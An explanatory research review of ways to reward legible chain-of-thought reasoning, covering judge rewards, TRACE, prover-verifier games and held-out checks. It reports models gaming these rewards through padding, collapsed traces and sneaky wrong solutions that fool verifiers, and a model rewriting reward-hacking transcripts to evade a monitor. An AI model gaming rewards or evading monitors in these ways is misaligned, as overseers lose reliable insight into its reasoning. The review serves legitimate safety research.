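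In the last row, the readers were models of the same type, trained the same way from a different random seed. The Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning understood one another's traces less well than the fine-tuned models did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each reinforcement learning run drifted in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same tasks may be a poor monitor. However, the fine-tuned models were all trained on the same human solutions, which would by itself make their traces similar.

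The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the evidence is a single contrast because only one of the three models could already do the task. Qwen also comes from a different developer and is somewhat larger. The drift is mild. One of Llama's traces describes the shoes for a man's three children as two pairs of shoes for each child, which is clumsy but easy to understand. Another calculates 2 − 25 = 23. A reader model may fail to guess the answer because the arithmetic is muddled, rather than because the trace uses language in a new way. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of this is nearly as hard to read as the fragments that evaluators have found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.

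The same setup could test the claimed loss of accuracy from limiting drift. Researchers could repeat the Llama runs with KL penalties of several strengths and plot accuracy against how well the chat models follow the traces. If the theorem describes a practical problem, accuracy should fall as the traces become easier to follow, and more steeply for Llama than for Qwen.

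## Judge models as the reward, and the padding they accept

Perplexity and KL divergence measure how predictable a trace is, whether or not its steps make sense. A judge model can assess whether they do. M-Thinker used a judge only to compare intermediate results with those of an English solution. A developer can also write a general description of good reasoning and have the judge grade each trace against it.

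### How a judge's score enters the reward

A judge can return one grade for the whole trace, such as the 0-to-4 legibility grade of Emmons and colleagues, or it can apply a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give a common formula for turning true-or-false verdicts on a rubric into a reward:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

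Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. A readability rubric might give 3 points if each step follows from earlier ones, 2 if the trace explains its symbols, and −1 if it contains padding. A trace that meets both positive criteria would earn 5/5 = 1 without padding, or 4/5 = 0.8 with padding if the judge detects it.

The developer can then add this readability score to the reward for a correct answer, as in R = correctness + λ × readability. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead multiplies the score by a measure of the trace's usefulness, called uplift. In its method, TraceLift, the policy writes only the reasoning. A second model with fixed weights, the executor, reads it and writes the final answer or program. The uplift is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it.

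reward = 0.5 × (1 if the executor succeeds, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × judge score × uplift

| Trace | Executor succeeds | Judge score | Uplift | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, graded well | 1 | 0.9 | +0.5 | 0.725 |
| Helpful, graded badly | 1 | 0.3 | +0.5 | 0.575 |
| Not needed, graded well | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, graded badly | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.075 |
| Harmful, graded well | 0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.225 |

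These hypothetical figures show the effect of multiplying the judge's grade by the uplift. If the executor always solves a problem without help, no trace can have a positive uplift, so the policy can't earn a bonus on easy questions by writing filler that the judge likes. The formula works oddly for traces that make the executor do worse, because a bad grade makes the penalty smaller.

Han and colleagues trained their judge on 6,000 groups of traces, each with one good trace and several copies they had deliberately damaged, for example with arithmetic slips or content-free reasoning. Averaged over four coding benchmarks, TraceLift beat training on the executor's success alone by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points in three model families. TraceLift adds both the judge's score and the uplift, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the judge contributed.

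### TRACE: scoring the parts of an argument

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the structure of a trace's argument without checking whether any step is true. Its scorer, a small classifier followed by fixed rules, takes much less compute to run than a prompted judge. It still relies indirectly on judge models, because Kim and Yang trained the classifier on roughly 100,000 sentences labelled by GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

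The classifier gives each sentence any number of eight labels. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument: claim, data, warrant (why the data support the claim), backing (support for the warrant), qualifier (a hedge) and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, extend the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people supervise their own thinking. Fixed rules then compute

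TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

State validity compares each sentence's labels with a list of approved combinations and averages the overlap. "The answer is 12" is a plain claim and scores 1. "I think the answer is 12" adds a hedge and scores 0.5. A sentence that only monitors progress, such as "Wait, I need to be more careful", scores 0. Transition coherence looks at neighbouring sentences:

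transition coherence = ½ × (1 + (good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions)

Moving from data to a claim is a good transition, and moving from one hedge to another is a bad one.

Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the average TRACE score of a model's traces on a benchmark correlated at 0.74 with its accuracy there, compared with 0.22 for perplexity. Part of that correlation arises because Kim and Yang tried every arrangement of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with benchmark accuracy. A high score is also not direct evidence of readability. TRACE penalises hedges that would show a reader where the model was unsure.

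### Training on the TRACE score

Kim and Yang then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. The reward had three parts:

reward = 2 × correctness + TRACE + (2/π) × arctan(0.2 × number of sentences)

The last term rewards longer traces. It gives 0.50 for 5 sentences, 0.89 for 30, 0.92 for 40 and 0.97 for 100, so each extra sentence always adds something, though soon very little. Kim and Yang say in the main text that the term encourages traces of more than 30 sentences, and in an appendix that it aims at about 40 and discourages excessive verbosity. But the formula has no target length and never lowers the score for a longer trace.

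TRACE and the length term can each contribute at most 1, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. But when every output sampled for a question is right, their rewards differ only because of argument structure and length. Kim and Yang sampled four outputs per question, and the model started at about 75% accuracy on the test problems. If its accuracy on the training problems was similar, all four outputs were right on at least three questions in ten.

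| Training | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.75 | 55.80 |
| Correctness and length | 77.86 | 57.93 |
| Correctness, length and TRACE | 84.69 | 59.90 |

Adding TRACE raised accuracy by 6.8 points on GSM8K and by 2.0 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions the model had not trained on, so this reward carried no legibility tax. Kim and Yang conclude that the score guides the model towards sounder reasoning. Penalising hedges may instead have stopped a small model from getting lost in repeated self-checks, which would also raise accuracy. The results for the trained models include only accuracy, not readers' assessments of the traces, so they can't show that anyone would find the new traces easier to follow.

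### What the score rewarded on its own

In preliminary runs with parts of the reward removed, Kim and Yang found that training on TRACE alone collapsed the traces to a single claim followed by minimal evidence, with no hedging. This happened because both parts of TRACE are averages, so a trace with one sentence of data and one claim scores 1 on both state validity and transition coherence, which gives it a perfect total. By comparison, the highest average in the benchmark comparison was 0.773, for GPT-OSS-120B on college physics.

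The length term stopped the collapse but led to padding. When trained with TRACE and length but no reward for correct answers, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that had nothing to do with the facts of the problem. A policy can produce many sentences with the right labels in the right order without solving anything, because the classifier labels "Therefore the total is 40" as a claim whether or not the total is 40.

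Kim and Yang report that adding the correctness reward mitigated both patterns, but they describe each failure in a single sentence and give no counts. The correctness reward discourages entirely irrelevant traces, because they would rarely lead to the right answer. It does much less to discourage adding a few irrelevant but well-formed sentences to a working solution, because these would leave the answer unchanged and raise the length term.

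### When every trace gets the same score

If a judge gives every trace in a group the same score, that score has no effect on GRPO's advantages, just as correctness has none when every answer is right. A judge that gives nearly every trace full marks therefore provides almost no training signal, whatever its weight in the reward. The 0-to-4 legibility judge of Emmons and colleagues might be close to this point before training begins, since it gave all five models they studied more than 97% of the maximum score.

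TraceLift multiplies its judge's score by uplift, so if the judge scored every trace 1, the reward would still depend on the uplift, but the judge would have no effect on it. The executor's success rate without a trace is the same for all traces on a question, so it would cancel when those traces are compared, and the policy would in effect be training on the executor's success alone.

A nearly saturated judge can do more damage than a fully saturated one. Suppose all eight outputs for a question are correct, and the judge gives seven traces a 4 and one a 3. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the trace scored 3 has an advantage of −2.65 and the others have +0.38. If the 3 was a mistake by the judge, the policy update gives that mistake as much weight as it would give a real difference in quality.

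Zhang and colleagues measured how often rewards tie. They trained two small models on open-ended questions in medicine and science, with eight responses per question and one of two judges, and recorded the rewards during the first 80 training steps. They counted pairs of responses in the same group with identical rewards, and uniform groups, in which all eight rewards were identical. In most settings, between a quarter and a half of the pairs were tied. The table shows two cases, both with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, in which changing the judge's instructions made ties far more common.

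| Judge and subject | Instructions | Tied pairs (%) | Uniform groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Explain, then give a verdict | 34.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Give a verdict only | 69.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Check one criterion per call | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, science | Check all criteria in one call | 63.6 | 33.8 |

In the second and fourth rows, more than a third of the groups provided no signal. Checking all criteria in one call also made the smaller judge more lenient at every position in the rubric, which pushes scores towards the maximum.

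Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings, and the trained models scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. But the ratings were not consistently more accurate. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its ratings agreed less with a panel of stronger models than its verdicts did in all four settings, although the policies trained on the ratings usually did better. These judges graded answers against several criteria written for each question. A readability judge that gives a single grade from 0 to 4 would probably produce more ties, because eight outputs cannot all get different grades on a five-point scale.

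A stricter judge can also separate the outputs, but it can introduce errors that the policy then generalises. In Yue and Vance (2026), *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a strict judge rejected eleven of a model's twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model learned to reply "I don't know" to 98% of such questions that it could previously answer.

### Rewarding traces that matter and suffice

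Well-formed filler can raise a grade for how a reasoning trace reads more easily than it can raise a measure of what the trace does. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of the second kind.

Causal importance tests whether the model uses its own trace. The researchers cut the trace after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace. They repeat this for every k and average the differences:

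causal importance = average over k of JS( p_k , p_full )

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence. A score of 0 means the model's answer was fixed before it began to reason.

Sufficiency tests whether another model can get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the stated answer, then ask GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow the trace once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The measure was inspired by earlier work that trained models to write solutions a verifier could check. Yu and colleagues call it permissive because a trace can score 1 without containing every necessary step.

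Outcome-based training often failed to improve either measure. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and reasoning task, causal importance fell on 19 and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without a trace was about as accurate. In the most extreme example, a Llama model they trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its trace, a phrase from the instructions in its prompt. The same training helped on tasks that required real working. On hard competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

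When one of the two measures was added to the reward, with weights of up to 1, that measure rose and the other generally rose with it, while final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three further runs with the causal-importance reward confirmed the accuracy result, although outcome-only training improved faster in the early steps. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded. The rise in the unrewarded measure is useful evidence because training did not directly reward it, but the two measures are not fully independent, since both tended to be higher for longer traces in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

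A policy could raise sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, as M-Thinker's Thai trace did, because the verifier could then solve the problem from the copy. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of the score that deletes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer, and the gains remained. That check does not cover causal importance, which a policy can raise by padding. Suppose a trace of 100 tokens settles the answer at token 50, so that half of the cuts change the prediction. If the policy adds 100 tokens of preamble, 150 of 200 cuts change it, and the score rises by half although the reasoning is identical.

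The traces show little sign of this. GPT-4o-mini checked them for concrete intermediate steps, explicit calculations and varied reasoning vocabulary. Both rewards made steps and calculations more common but left the vocabulary less varied than after fine-tuning on example traces. Less varied wording is not necessarily harder to read, and a plain list of calculations may be easier to follow than elegant prose. The loss of variety shows that the policy was settling into a narrower style, but neither measure records how that style reads to a person.

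### Padding to reach a length

The clearest published examples of padding come from rewards based directly on length. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, the SPAR team hoped that tight length limits would push a model toward compressed reasoning that still worked. They used Big-Math, a large set of math problems, to train a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The prompt stated a token budget, and the reward combined correctness with closeness to that budget.

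The first training runs mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model used about 270 tokens on problems with the 10-token budget and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% for the 500-token budget. With 500 tokens to fill, it occasionally invented a second problem. In the published example, a test has two stages with 3 and 5 possible plans, and the task is to count the combinations. The model correctly reasons that 3 × 5 = 15 in a short trace. In its answer, it says it will solve "both problems", repeats the multiplication, and presents the token-budget instruction as Problem 2. It then says this problem seems incomplete, asks for more details, and gives 15 again.

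Every sentence of that response is fluent English, and the calculation is right. A language detector would pass it, and a perplexity score would probably favour it. The extra text is in the answer, not the trace, so a score that covered only the trace would also miss it.

Another run used a budget of 50 tokens for every problem and lasted about 30,000 examples. By the end, the model had mostly stopped calculating and adjusted its wording to hit 50 tokens exactly. In one problem, A runs 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds, and the task is to find the winning margin in metres. The model wrote that the speeds and the time difference "are known", stated twice that the result is 14 metres, and stopped. The repeated sentence fills out the budget, but the trace contains no calculation for a reader to check. B needs 25 seconds and has covered 144 metres when A finishes, so the right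 answer is 56 metres.

The reward penalised even small deviations from the length budget, so the policy kept matching it more closely at the expense of accuracy. Allowing a margin around the budget without penalty worked somewhat better. In a run that gradually lowered the budget, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. That model tended to list its plan in the trace and do the calculations in the answer.

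### Fluent padding under judges

The SPAR reward counted tokens, so its padding only had to be long. Padding that satisfies a judge would also have to look like reasoning, and there is little direct evidence of such padding in reasoning traces. Kim and Yang's run with TRACE and length comes closest, but it used a classifier instead of a judge, did not reward correctness, and explicitly rewarded length.

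Yue and Vance provide cleaner evidence on short factual answers. They found that most of a grader's correct or mistaken judgments about single answers have little effect on new questions, but its preferences about the form of an answer spread widely. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. With one ordinary judge, OLMo-2-13B, a Llama model began to answer one set of questions in full sentences, twice as long as before. The model also corrected more of its earlier mistakes than it did under the other graders, so the longer answers were not all padding. Form carries over because a model can apply the same style to any question. A model can also use stock explanatory phrases in any trace, so a judge that favoured them would probably spread them too.

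The concern predates reasoning models and goes back at least to 2022, when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described a length bias. Kim and Yang cite later surveys reporting that language-model judges sometimes favour verbose answers, and a study that found models could win comparisons by matching a judge's stylistic preferences without reasoning well.

Developers now design against this bias. Han and colleagues built their training data so that a trace would not score well merely for being fluent or verbose. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a judge choose among finished answers and told it not to reward an answer for being longer.

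Recent judges may also favor length less. Kim and Yang had GPT-4.1 choose between responses from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the response with the longer reasoning won only 37% of the time in mathematics, 44% in coding and 48% in creative writing. The comparison involved only two models, and QwQ-32B's reasoning was longer on average, so GPT-4.1 may have found DeepSeek-R1's mathematics better regardless of length. It also involved no training. A judge that is neutral about length across ordinary responses could still score some kind of filler highly, and a policy would need many training steps to find it.

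## Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

If a judge model's weights are fixed, filler that scores well once will keep scoring well. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained the scoring model in every round on the text that had most recently misled it. They were then at OpenAI, and they adapted a game that Anil and co-authors had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The team hoped that solutions a weak model can check would also be easier for people to check.

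They call solutions checkable when two conditions hold. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a prover trained to mislead it. They prove that both conditions hold at the game's equilibria, but the proof assumes provers that can produce any text, and training may never reach an equilibrium. In practice they looked for approximate versions of both.

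### One round of the game

The prover and verifier were both from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pre-training compute. The team lightly fine-tuned both on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and split the combined set evenly between the two models.

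In the verifier phase, the verifier trains on a balanced mix of the prover's correct and wrong solutions, and learns to score a correct solution above a wrong one for the same problem. The first verifier trains only on solutions from the starting prover. Later verifiers also train on solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.

In the prover phase, the prompt assigns the prover one of two roles at random. The helpful prover has to write a clear, detailed solution, and the sneaky prover also has to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful solutions that are correct and score highly, and sneaky solutions that are wrong and score highly. In the main experiment, the phase stops once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models then return to their starting weights, and only the new solutions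 carry over to the next round, where they are added to the verifier's training data.

The most effective version of the reward compares solutions to the same problem in the same role. It subtracts the group's average verifier score from each solution's score and gives −1 to any solution below the average.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward, helpful role | Reward, sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
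| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution in the third row gets a lower reward than the wrong one in the second. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put the verifier's score ahead of correctness, which may explain some of the method's loss of accuracy.

They also tried a gated reward, which gives the verifier's score only to solutions that fit their role and −2 to all others. It is closer to the theory but gave worse training results. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed so much in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then score solutions by style and learn little about mathematical errors. With the first reward, the styles also separated in early rounds, but by the last round the classifier's accuracy was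 close to chance.

### What people could check, and what it cost

For comparison, the team trained the same prover only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose a great deal, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions from the starting model, from two stages of the correctness-only run, and from the helpful prover after each round. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator, and about half of the solutions were wrong. The team collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.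 Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

Over the rounds of the game, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its final accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% when trained for correctness alone, a legibility tax of about 20 points.

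That estimate is rough, for reasons the 2024 paper mostly acknowledges. The team could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable, but knew of no principled way to choose when. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover. If so, part of the tax comes from training one model in two opposed roles rather than from readability. The 45-second time limit also affects the estimate, since a solution that works a problem three ways is hard to finish reading in that time even if every line is clear.

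### Wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones

In the first few rounds, the verifier scored the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as high as correct ones or higher, including some that were absurd. In one problem, a student spends three hours on three exams, with 45 minutes on the first and twice that on the second, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. A high-scoring solution from round 0 adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts to get 33. Another, from early in round 1, answers a question about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade".

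By round 3 the mistakes were harder to find. In one solution, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution's only error is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. This makes the answer four gallons and $100 each, instead of three gallons and $75 each. When GPT-4 graded small portions of such solutions, the average grade rose over the rounds but the lowest stayed low, as would happen if each solution had a single well-hidden error.

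Each round's exploits went into the next verifier's training data, so the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find an exploit that worked. The team also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers, using three different rewards. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, but two of the three kept succeeding until round 4 when it had a thousandth. A fixed judge corresponds to stopping at round 0, so this is fairly direct evidence that retraining makes a score harder to game, at least for the attacks the team tried.

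Kirchner and colleagues also report that the later sneaky solutions misled people more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have had the same effect.

### How small the verifier should be

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak and poorly legible solutions |
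| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar course in each case, with a more accurate helpful prover and a verifier that was harder to mislead |
| Equal | Accurate but poorly legible solutions, and no gain in the verifier's robustness |

The published sample for the smallest verifier shows what an overly weak checker accepts. The problem asks how old a man is if he is five times as old as his daughter and she is three times as old as a three-year-old. The solution repeatedly promises to introduce useful notations and concepts, starts counting dollars, and concludes that he paid $385. This is padding, and a verifier that can't follow the arithmetic has little else to judge.

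The team suspects that an equal-sized verifier fails for a different reason. A prover much like the verifier can more easily reproduce its mistakes, so it keeps finding exploits in its sneaky role. The team can't rule out poor settings as the cause at either extreme of verifier size, because it tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one size. The human ratings for the equal-sized case also come from the flawed pilot.

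A robust verifier doesn't guarantee readable text either. In another experiment, the team dropped the two roles, rewarded the prover for the verifier's score alone, and retrained the verifier each time the prover's accuracy collapsed. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, but people were no better at judging the solutions, although this too was measured only in the pilot.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

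Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They proposed using a second model to turn the finished solution into a readable proof. Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, built this in February 2026 and called it a decoupled prover-verifier game.

A solver, Llama-2-7B, is first trained only for correct answers, then frozen. A translator with the same starting weights receives the problem and the solver's working, which it rewrites so that a verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it also receives the true answer and must argue for a different one. The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, is trained on the rewrites from all rounds so far to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The reward compares four rewrites of the same solution by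 rescaling their verifier scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Rewrite | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks its role (a faithful rewrite changes the solver's answer, or a sneaky one gives the true answer) | −2 |
| Fits its role, score at or below average | −2 |
| Sneaky, score above average | The score |
| Faithful, score above average, solver was right | The score |
| Faithful, score above average, solver was wrong | Minus the score |

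The last row penalises convincing rewrites of wrong answers, but the penalty is too small to discourage them. The highest possible value among four rescaled scores is about 1.7, so an above-average rewrite of a wrong solution always earns more than a below-average one, which earns −2. Training therefore still pushes the faithful translator to make the solver's mistakes look good. The trained solver was wrong on 43% of test problems, so this situation is common, and the only safeguard is a verifier that can't be misled.

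On 1,024 test problems, the tax disappeared.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The solver and the translated version differ by a single problem, which is nearly guaranteed because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer. The translator's reported faithfulness of 99.8% shows only that it copied that answer, since the score compares final answers and not the steps.

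The 22.3% for the ordinary game exaggerates the contrast. It is about a quarter of the gain from correctness-only training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiments. Kim and Lee used different models and a different training algorithm, and they stopped the ordinary game at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They also point out that their baseline prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which could be another main cause of the tax. The decoupled system wrote its proof from a full solution. Testing a baseline prover with a private scratchpad would show how much the separate translator contributes.

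The larger gap is in the evidence for readability. Kim and Lee ran no human evaluation and rely on the finding that rewrites became shorter and more structured over eight rounds. The one problem they published raises doubts that the rewrites also became more readable. The task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After round 8, it calculates 126 and then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. To a reader who checks only the written steps, the wrong answer would seem better supported than the right one.

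### Checkable reasoning without a tax

Other results suggest that the tax depends on what the weaker model has to do. Roytburg and colleagues used small models only to measure how much a trace helps them. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned a similar test into a reward. They cut off a 7-billion-parameter policy's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and a frozen 3-billion-parameter model finished it. The policy earned 1 if the smaller model reached the right answer, plus 0.1 if the policy's own answer was right, plus a format reward.

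Accuracy was higher than with ordinary outcome-based training: 77.0% versus 76.2% on MATH-500, 92.0% versus 89.4% on GSM8K, and 14.8% versus 11.6% on AIME 2024. Unlike the verifier's score in the 2024 game, this reward tests correctness, so a persuasive route to a wrong answer never earns it. But it is still a fixed score, and a policy could earn it by stating the answer in the first third of the text, which would help the smaller model a great deal without explaining the solution.

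Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern without a readability reward. They chose eight puzzle tasks on which outcome-based training had produced traces that were almost useless to a verifier. Before outcome-based training, they fine-tuned the policy on explanations that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. Their sufficiency score, which measures whether another model can get the answer from the trace, ended at about 0.65 with 64 of these examples and below 0.1 without them. Accuracy stalled at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The explanations probably also taught the policy how to solve the puzzles, so the gains can't all be attributed to readability. But when a model hasn't yet learned to work through a task step by step, training can make its work easier to check and its answers more accurate at the same time.

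### A checkable solution is not a record of the reasoning

In the 2024 game, the prover's only written reasoning was its solution, so the reward shaped the reasoning itself. But Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether a reader can verify the solution, however the prover arrived at it. That is enough for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right, but not for a monitor looking for memorised answers or signs of intended misbehaviour.

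Decoupling widens this gap. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. If a solver had recalled an answer from its training data, the translator would get a higher reward for inventing a clean derivation than for honestly reporting the recall, and the reader would see only the derivation.

Using a translator leaves the solver's trace free of any readability reward. Kirchner and colleagues favoured this approach partly because they worried that training pressure on the reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. A monitor can still use the original trace as evidence, but outcome-based training may have made it hard to read.

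## Keeping some readability measurements out of the reward

Checking whether a reasoning trace is readable takes a diagnostic that is kept out of the reward. This is true whether the developer leaves the trace unscored or rewards it for its language, its predictability or a judge's approval.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose 30% of models trained with a readability reward game it, so their traces score well without being readable. A developer tests each finished model with a readability measurement kept out of the reward. The test catches 80% of the models that game the reward and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Of 1,000 models, 300 game the reward, and 60 of them pass the test. Of the other 700, 630 pass. So 60 of the 690 models that pass, or about 9%, game the reward, compared with 30% of all the models.

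If the developer adds the test to the training and continues until the model passes, every model will pass. A pass then no longer separates the two groups, and the chance of gaming is still 30%. This is the worst case, because it assumes that the extra training teaches a model to pass without fixing what was wrong. If the training repaired half of the 240 models that the test had caught, the chance would be 18%, but the score would look the same in both cases.

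The last column below depends only on how much more often sound models pass than gaming ones.

| How the developer uses the test | Gaming models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a passing model games the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on the finished model | 20% | 90% | 9% |
| Once, but gaming the reward also fools half the test | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| On ten checkpoints of one run, accepting any that passes | 89% | about 100% | 28% |
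| In training, until the model passes | 100% | 100% | 30% |

### How a held-out score leaks

The two middle rows show how a score can lose most of its value even when it isn't part of the reward. In the second row, the held-out score shares a weakness with the rewarded one. Two judge models may both give higher scores to phrases such as "let me verify this step", so a policy that learns to use the phrase to raise one judge's score also raises the other's. If this halves the test's catch rate to 40%, a pass lowers the chance of gaming only to 22%. A useful diagnostic therefore has to fail in different ways from the reward, and a second judge with a similar prompt probably doesn't.

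The third row assumes that a run either games the reward throughout or not at all, and that the test makes independent errors on each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). A run that games the reward then has ten chances to pass by mistake. Zhang and colleagues kept the best of 24 checkpoints when they trained M-Thinker. If 24 checkpoints were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would be about two standard deviations too high.

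A third leak occurs between models. Developers often start by fine-tuning a new model on traces from an older one, and the new model can pick up habits that the older one learned under a reward. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such a chain in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Early in training, the model learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Even if a developer keeps every readability score out of the new model's reward, the model could still show the effects of an earlier model's reward.

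The same report gives a rough measure of how repeated access to a score can help a model evade detection. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. When the model had a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still triggered the monitor often enough to count as a severe issue. When it had up to ten rounds of five variants each and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train against the monitor. That is fair, but it means the monitor's reliability depends on keeping it out of training.

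### A probe that failed once it became the reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, shows the difference between reading a score and training on the same score. It uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown puzzles. Each puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target, and the model must write an equation that uses each number once and equals the target. A program can check the answer exactly.

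Over 100 steps of outcome-based training, the model's accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. The students then trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations at the end of the trace, whether the answer would be correct. On puzzles outside the training set, the probe ranked a random correct solution above a random wrong one about 98% of the time.

The probe was an excellent diagnostic. When the students sampled 16 solutions per puzzle and took the one the probe rated highest, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles where the probe's confidence was highest, 98% of its answers were right. The probe's average rating was also within 0.4 points of the model's accuracy on the whole set.

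They then replaced the reward with the probe's rating. The exact checker still scored every solution, but its score only went into a log.

| Training step | Probe's average rating (the reward) | Exact checker's average score (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The checker gives 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer, so accuracy fell by more than the checker's score did. On a separate set of puzzles, the share of first answers that were correct fell from 55.0% to 23.6%. The probe's rating and the checker's score rose together for the first 20 steps, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. In a second run, which started from the model as it was before outcome-based training, the probe's rating also reached 0.99, but the checker's score was already falling by step 20.

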